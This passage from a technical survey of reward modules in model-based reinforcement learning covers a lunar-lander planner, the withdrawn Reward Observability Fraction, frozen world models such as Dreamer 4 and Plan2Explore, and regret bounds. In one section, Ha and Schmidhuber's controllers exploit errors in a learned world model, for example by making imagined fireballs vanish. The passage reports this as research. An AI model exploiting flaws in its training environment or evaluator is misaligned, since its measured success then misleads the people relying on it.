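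The planner could still fly well, averaging +162.8 over 20 episodes in one comparison, with no return below −100. The ordinary rewards already discourage speed and tilt, and Smolyanskiy and Shock attribute the planner's slow, straight descents to them. The score therefore doesn't show that the crash penalty is almost absent from the plans. Someone reading the predicted rewards of an imagined crash would conclude that the agent puts little weight on avoiding crashes. If a person tried to make the agent more cautious by changing the module's output wherever the latent state clearly represents a crash, the change might have little effect on planning, because the imagined states seldom represent one.

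One remedy is to train the module on imagined states, as Li and colleagues did with their extra reward loss, but that loss helped in some mazes and hurt in another. Such training also cannot recover information that the latent state has lost. If the imagined states before a crash look the same as those before a safe landing, a module trained on them will learn the average of the two rewards.

### The Reward Observability Fraction

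The first version of the lunar-lander study proposed a way to detect such problems without running the planner, based on how the reward module uses the two parts of the latent state. As in Dreamer, the latent state consists of a recurrent state h (here 256 numbers) and a state z (16 numbers). On real data, a new observation corrects z immediately but affects h only at the next update. In imagination, no observation corrects either of them.

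The idea was that a reward module is at risk if it relies on the parts of the latent state that observations normally correct, since those corrections stop in imagination. The Reward Observability Fraction (ROF) measures this reliance. The reward gradient gives the change in predicted reward for a small change in each latent number. The observable directions are the changes to the latent state that would alter the model's predicted observations at some point in the next 25 steps. ROF is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in those directions.

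Suppose the latent state has two numbers and the reward gradient is (3, 4). If only the first number affects the predicted observations, ROF is 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36. In one training run, ROF had a rank correlation of −0.71 with the planner's return, so planning tended to be better when ROF was lower. The first version combined ROF with three other measures into a score for choosing among saved copies of the world model.

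But ROF depends on how the network scales its latent numbers. If the network stored the second number at half its size and the later layers compensated, every prediction would stay the same, but the gradient would become (3, 8) and ROF would fall to 9/73 = 0.12.

For the current version, Smolyanskiy and Shock recomputed ROF after rescaling the latent state by how much it varies across the validation data. The rescaled ROF stays the same under any invertible linear change of the latent coordinates. Across 12 runs, it was essentially unrelated to the original ROF, with a rank correlation of −0.09. On Reacher, a robot-arm task, rescaling changed the correlation between ROF and return from positive to negative in all eight runs. They no longer use ROF to compare models of different sizes or models for different tasks.

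### A reward module that reads z alone

As a more direct test, Smolyanskiy and Shock retrained the world model with a reward module that received only z. All other modules started from the same weights as in the ordinary version. They did this on two types of graphics card, the RTX 5090 and the RTX 3080, and compared each run with an ordinary run on the same card.

| Card | Reward module reads | ROF late in training | Peak return (smoothed) | Average return, last ten checkpoints |
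|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | h and z | 0.221 | 168.0 | 157.6 |
| RTX 5090 | z only | 0.280 | 143.0 | 124.1 |
| RTX 3080 | h and z | 0.196 | 99.0 | −31.9 |
| RTX 3080 | z only | 0.284 | 107.7 | 15.1 |

The change raised ROF on both cards. Rescaling shrank the difference for the RTX 3080 pair by about half but did not change its sign. On the RTX 5090, returns were lower with the module that read only z, which is consistent with part of the reward depending on history stored in h. The ordinary reward is a change between two observations, and the current observation and action explain only 29% of its variance. Adding the next observation and leaving out final steps raises this to 97%.

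On the RTX 3080, both versions learned to fly and then got much worse as training continued, which Smolyanskiy and Shock call collapse. They ran this pair to test whether collapse happens because the module reads reward information from h. The version without h declined at almost the same rate, so direct access to h was not the cause. The test doesn't rule out errors in h as the cause, because the model computes z from h in imagination, and those errors can still reach a module that reads only z.

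The comparison measures ROF and return, not the error in the predicted rewards, so it can't show whether predicting reward from z alone made the imagined rewards more accurate, for example by bringing the predicted crash penalty closer to −100.

### Claims that the current version withdraws

The first version claimed that ROF tracks collapse and can select a good checkpoint offline. Further runs contradicted this. Within single runs, the correlation between ROF and return ranged from −0.71 to +0.79. Both positive and negative correlations appeared among runs that collapsed and among runs that didn't. When ROF did turn, it usually turned after the return had. Smolyanskiy and Shock set a warning rule based on ROF using 19 runs, then applied it to 12 later ones. It caught two collapses, missed six and raised one false alarm.

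The current version also withdraws the first version's claim that an actor and critic trained in imagination beat a model-free agent by about 24.5 points. Each agent's score came from the best of its 20 checkpoints, chosen on the same episodes that produced the score. On 100 new episodes, the agent trained in imagination averaged 189.5 and the model-free agent 183.7, a difference within the noise. The agent trained in imagination still needed about 65 times fewer real training steps.

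Standard measures of prediction didn't reveal the collapse either. Validation loss kept improving while planning failed. In one group of five runs, the run with the worst late validation loss had by far the best return. The error in the total reward predicted over 25 imagined steps also kept falling through training in 10 of 12 runs, and the other two had never planned well. This measure applies the reward module to imagined states, but it uses the human pilots' actions rather than the planner's. The crash result also shows that the module can do badly on rare events even when the average error is falling.

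Smolyanskiy and Shock then screened 27 offline measures, each summarised in four ways. None of the 108 resulting candidates did better than chance could explain, given the number tested. The best candidate's rank correlation with one measure of performance had an absolute value of 0.82 on 17 runs, but its correlations on 12 new runs were only −0.17 and −0.09.

Collapse was common in lunar lander but hard to predict. Five of eight runs with different random seeds collapsed, while none of the Reacher runs with the same seeds did. In Reacher, the current observation and action explain almost all of the reward. With the same seed, data and settings, one lunar-lander run collapsed on the RTX 3080 but not on the RTX 5090.

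The faulty crash prediction doesn't explain collapse by itself, because the imagined penalty was just as weak in runs that kept planning well. Most collapsed runs also didn't become more optimistic than healthy ones. The planner's predicted return near the ground doubled only in the most severe case, where the real return fell to −17. Smolyanskiy and Shock recommend a small amount of testing with the planner in the real environment, since none of the measures they computed from recordings could replace it.

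## Training in separate phases: frozen world models

The lunar-lander planner never changed the world model it used. Some agents likewise train the world model, stop updating it, and only then train a policy or run a planner against it. If the encoder and the reward module are both frozen, the module gives the same output for the same observations however long the policy trains, so the policy's objective can't cause drift. But freezing also preserves any errors the module already has, and the policy may later reach situations the module never trained on. Freezing also doesn't guarantee good planning, as the collapses in the lunar-lander study showed.

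### World Models: three networks trained in turn

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained three networks one after another. A vision network learned to compress each game image into a short list of numbers, z. A recurrent memory network then learned to predict the next z from the current z, the action and its own memory h. A small controller learned to choose actions based on z and h. The first two networks could have been trained together, but they found it more practical to train them separately. Both of the paper's experiments used 10,000 episodes of random play as training data.

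In the first experiment, a car-racing game, the world model never received the reward. An evolutionary search chose the controller's 867 weights by the score they earned in the real game. The agent averaged 906 points, just above the 900 needed to solve the game. A controller given z but not h averaged 632. This agent has no reward module, so its objective can't be read from the world model.

In the second experiment, the agent had to dodge fireballs for as long as possible, and the controller trained entirely inside the frozen model. The memory network also learned to predict whether the agent would die in the next frame. The reward was fixed at 1 for every step survived.

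The early controllers exploited the model. They found movements that stopped the imagined monsters from firing, or made fireballs vanish in mid-air. Ha and Schmidhuber countered this by raising the model's temperature setting, which made its predictions more random.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
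| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the imagined monsters never fired, so the controller survived for almost the full 2,100 steps in the model. In the actual game it did worse than random play, which survived 210 steps. The reward rule was correct throughout. The tenfold overestimate came entirely from the imagined game, and freezing the model did not prevent it.

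The last two rows show that the best controller came from a temperature of 1.15, even though the model's estimate of survival was 16% too low there and within 3% of the truth at 1.30. These percentages are rough because survival times varied by hundreds of steps between episodes.

For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeatedly collecting new data with the current controller, retraining the memory network to predict reward as well, and then retraining the controller. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes their staged training as clear and stable, but says it limits how far the representation can adapt to the task. That limit motivated agents such as Dreamer, whose reward loss trains the latent state.

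### Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4 returned to separate training phases on a much larger scale. It learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game during training. Its encoder and decoder are together called the tokenizer, and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, predicts the next latent state.

| Phase | What trains | Training objective | What stays frozen |
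|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first part | Tokenizer | Image reconstruction | Nothing |
| 1, second part | Transformer | Video prediction | Tokenizer |
| 2 | Transformer, reward module, policy | Video prediction, reward prediction, imitation of the players | Tokenizer |
| 3 | Policy and value module | Reinforcement learning in imagined rollouts | Tokenizer, transformer, reward module |

The reward module therefore starts training after the world model, but the transformer that provides its input is not yet frozen. In phase 2, the reward module and the policy use the same transformer output, so the imitation loss can also change the reward module's input. Some drift is possible in this phase, as in MuZero, although the reward loss is active throughout. In phase 3, the reward module and everything upstream of it are frozen.

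In a footnote, Hafner and colleagues say that training the whole transformer in phase 3, instead of freezing it, gives small additional benefits but takes more computation. The video, imitation and reward losses must also stay on so that each part keeps its function. The paper gives no figures for this variant.

The module's training rewards come from event labels in the recordings and are 1 for completing one of 20 tasks, such as mining a log, and 0 otherwise. The module receives the current task as an input, so the same situation can have a different reward under each task. At each step it predicts the current reward and the rewards of the next eight steps. The later predictions depend on what the recorded players tended to do next, so only the first is a reward for the current situation. The player completes a task in half of the training sequences, which, as with prioritised replay, can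 make the module overestimate uncertain rewards.

Hafner and colleagues compared versions of the agent over 1,000 games each.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, trained from scratch | 53.8% | 4.3% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Imitation, built on the vision-language model Gemma 3 | 76.7% | 22.5% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Dreamer 4 after phase 2 | 89.4% | 27.8% | 16.9% | 0% |
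| Dreamer 4 after phase 3 | 90.1% | 39.5% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

The last two rows use the same world model and reward module, so the difference between them is the effect of training the policy against the frozen module. The reward predictions must have been informative enough to improve the policy, especially on the harder items.

This is weak evidence that the predictions have the right size, because the policy's training rule uses only whether an imagined return is above or below the value module's estimate. If the reward module predicted 0.1 instead of 1 for every completed task, the value estimates would shrink by the same factor and the policy would learn the same thing. None of the ablations removes the reward loss or trains the transformer in phase 3. The results also don't include reward error, although 10% of the recordings were set aside for evaluation.

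The agent also could not discover false rewards by acting on them. In the generated videos, inventory items are sometimes unclear or change over time, and many of the 20 tasks consist of crafting an item. An item that appears by mistake in an imagined rollout could therefore earn a reward. A penalty for departing from the phase 2 policy limits how far the agent can go in search of such errors.

### Differentiating through a fixed model

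An agent can use gradients from a world model without updating it. In November 2026, Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Joint World Action Models Through Differentiable Trajectory Optimization*, trained a generator that proposes a sequence of actions together with the latent states it intends to reach. An optimiser then adjusts the actions to minimise

J(Z, g) + λ_A d_A + λ_Z d_Z.

Z is the sequence of latent states that the frozen world model predicts for the adjusted actions. J is the squared distance between the last of these states and g, the encoded goal image. The other two terms keep the plan close to the proposed actions and states.

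The generator trains on the J of the optimised plan. To find how the plan changes with the proposal, Kim and Sreenath differentiate the conditions that the optimal plan satisfies, as Optimal Model Design does. The resulting gradient updates the world model in Optimal Model Design, but here it passes through the world model and updates only the generator.

This system has no reward module, and its training recordings contain no rewards. J is a fixed formula that applies only at the end of a plan. The encoder must stay frozen. If training on J could change it, the easiest way to reduce J would be to give every image the same latent state, which would make J 0 for every plan.

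Across seven visual control tasks, a generator trained only to imitate recordings had an average success rate of 79.9%. Sending the goal loss directly through the world model, without the optimiser, raised this to 85.7%, and the version with the optimiser reached 91.7%. Every version used the same frozen model, so the experiment doesn't show how much freezing it lowers performance. Success rates also don't measure how closely J follows the robot's real progress towards the goal.

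### When a frozen model goes stale

In a second paper from November 2026, *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues measured the downside directly. They trained language-model agents in two text-based environments, ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (elementary science tasks). The environment reward is 1 if the agent completes the task within 40 steps and 0 otherwise, so every step before the last has a reward of 0.

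A per-step reward module would help little here. Instead, the policy proposes four actions at each step and carries out the first. The world model predicts the text that each distinct action would produce, and the critic estimates the chance of success from that point. Training then makes the policy more likely to choose the action with the highest estimate. A gate sets the strength of this signal according to how often similar comparisons have recently matched real outcomes.

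In ScienceWorld, the predicted text can also indicate that the task has succeeded or failed, and the method then replaces the critic's estimate with 1 or 0. This outcome is the only prediction that corresponds directly to environment reward. The critic estimates the current policy's chance of success, so its estimates should change as the policy improves, even if the task stays the same.

To test freezing, Gao and colleagues trained one agent whose world model stopped learning after a warm-up period. They compared it with agents whose world model kept learning from each new batch of experience, and with agents that received no signal from a world model. All three kinds collected experience in the same way.

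| World model | Training runs | Success on ALFWorld | Success on ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 3 | 78.5% | 40.8% |
| Frozen after warm-up | 1 | 76.3% | 38.7% |
| Updated throughout | 3 | 88.4% | 47.2% |

The frozen model was no better than having none. As the policy learned, it reached new states and proposed new actions, and the frozen model's predictions became less accurate. Late in ScienceWorld training, Gao and colleagues looked at pairs of actions from the same state that had led to different outcomes and had very different estimates. The frozen model ranked the successful action higher in 53–64% of these pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and 88–93% for the updated model. The gate often reduced the weight of the stale comparisons to zero, which leaves ordinary training and probably explains why the first two rows are so similar.

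The success rates for the frozen model come from a single run, and some other methods in the paper varied by more than 15 points between runs. The measured decline in prediction accuracy supports the direction of the result more than its size.

The updated world model was also protected from the policy's objective, because it trained only on predicting the next observation and shared no trainable weights with the policy or the critic. Blocking gradients was therefore enough to prevent the policy's training from causing drift, without a separate phase. Freezing the model had the additional effect of making it stale. Freezing can also save computation, and it is unavoidable for an agent such as Dreamer 4 that has no new data to learn from.

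Either kind of separation gives up the benefits of joint training, which helped D-TSN find routes that its independently trained counterpart missed. However, a reward module that keeps training can become less accurate in situations the agent no longer visits, because the policy determines which new data are collected. This happened to DreamerV2's reward module when it discarded all its old recordings.

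### Adding a reward module afterwards

If a world model doesn't depend on any particular reward, people can add a new reward after training it. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues built an agent called Plan2Explore to do this in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020). In its first phase, the agent explores without any environment reward. Five small networks each predict the encoding of the next image, and the agent seeks out states where their predictions disagree, since the model is most uncertain there.

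In the second phase, the agent receives a reward function for a task. It labels all its old recordings with the new rewards, fits a reward module to the labels, and trains a new actor and critic in imagined rollouts. In the strictest version of the test, it gets no further experience. On a set of simulated control tasks, Plan2Explore performed nearly as well as a Dreamer agent that had received the reward from the start, and it did better on one of them.

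Sekar and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments on whether behaviour follows a replaced reward. They added three tasks to a simulated cheetah's usual task of running forward: running backward, flipping forward and flipping backward. The reward for running backward, for example, is the backward speed divided by 10 metres per second, limited to between 0 and 1. Plan2Explore did well on all four tasks. An agent that had collected its data while learning to run forward did well on that task, but did about as badly on the other three as an agent that had explored at random.

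Plan2Explore's returns are better evidence of reward fidelity than an ordinary score because the new actor and critic learned about the task only through the reward module. The cheetah could not have learned to run backward from a module whose predictions were unrelated to backward speed. The returns don't establish that the predictions had the right size.

The forward-running agent's recordings probably contained few flips, so both the reward module and the transition function had little to learn from, which may explain its failure. Its latent state may also have left out information that running forward doesn't require. In either case, a correct new reward would not be enough, as Sharma and colleagues found for transition models trained on one reward.

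This procedure relabels every recording and trains a new actor and critic, so unlike the local reward changes in the LoCA experiments, it leaves no trace of the old reward. However, it requires retraining after every edit. These experiments also replaced the whole objective, and none of them changed the module's output for one situation and checked that behaviour changed only there.

#### How good the world model has to be

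Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, asked what a reward-free world model needs if the reward could later be anything. They measure the result by regret, the return of the best policy minus the return of the policy that is best according to the model. For every reward function with values between 0 and 1,

regret ≤ 4γ/(1 − γ)² × E.

E is the average transition error under an exploration policy that seeks out the model's worst errors. This error is the distance between the predicted and true probabilities of the next latent state, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Since the exploration policy doesn't depend on the reward, people can in principle reduce the bound before choosing a task. Rigter and colleagues therefore collect more data in the versions of an environment where they estimate the model's error is largest. This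 produced more robust policies than several other ways of choosing the data.

With γ = 0.9, the factor in front of E is 360. Regret can't exceed 10, the largest possible return, so the bound is useful only if E is below 0.028.

The bound also assumes that the reward function is known exactly in latent space. If a learned module replaces it and has an error of at most ε in any situation, the same kind of argument adds at most 2ε/(1 − γ) to the bound, or 20ε here. The second assumption, that the latent state contains everything any future reward might depend on, is harder to meet because a world model trained without reward keeps mainly what helps it predict observations.

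Suppose a frozen latent state records the position of a robot's arm but not whether the lever beside it has moved. If the lever has moved in 60% of the recordings with the arm raised, the best possible reward module predicts 0.6 for all of them, although the true rewards are 0 and 1. More reward labels would not help, because the latent state lacks the information the module needs. Letting the reward loss train the encoder would fix this, as it did for the lever in the HarmonyDream experiments, but the world model would then no longer be frozen.

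### Computing the reward from predictions

Sometimes the reward is a known function of the observation, so an agent can compute it without a learned module. Schubert, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this for most of their experiments in *A Generalist Dynamics Model for Control*. They trained a transformer to predict the observations that follow a sequence of actions. A planner then used it to simulate many random action sequences, computed the reward of each predicted observation, and carried out the first action of the best sequence. The transformer can also predict the reward directly.

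The comparison used a task in which a cart has to swing up a pole and balance it. Planning with predicted rewards was only marginally worse than planning with computed ones. The training data came mostly from expert behaviour, while the planner tried random actions, so the predicted rewards had to be useful for actions that were rare in the data. This is encouraging for learned reward modules, but the result comes from a single, simple task, and the comparison measured the planner's return, not the reward error. The difference might be much larger in tasks where the reward depends on a rare event such as a crash.

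A computed reward is exact on real observations, and anyone can read its formula. If a planner uses it, an edit also takes effect at the next decision, without retraining. In a rollout, however, the reward depends on predicted observations. Ha and Schmidhuber's rule of 1 per step and the hand-written reward in Talvitie's video game were both correct, but both led to bad behaviour in a flawed model. Computing the reward is also usually infeasible when the observations are images. Schubert and colleagues note that planning from pixels would therefore require predicted rewards.

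LeCun's hard-wired cost module, described in the first section, would apply a fixed formula to a learned representation. For the cost to keep its meaning, the encoder would also have to be frozen or trained on a loss that preserves the information the formula uses.

Kim and Sreenath's planner comes close to this arrangement, with a fixed cost formula and a frozen encoder. A person changes its objective by supplying a different goal image. Each test began from a different recorded situation and used the image from 25 steps later as the goal, so the 91.7% success rate shows that behaviour follows the goal when it changes. Those goals were all near the start and came from recorded behaviour, where a frozen model is most likely to be accurate. A goal image also can't specify a cost for events along the way, such as a penalty for knocking something over.
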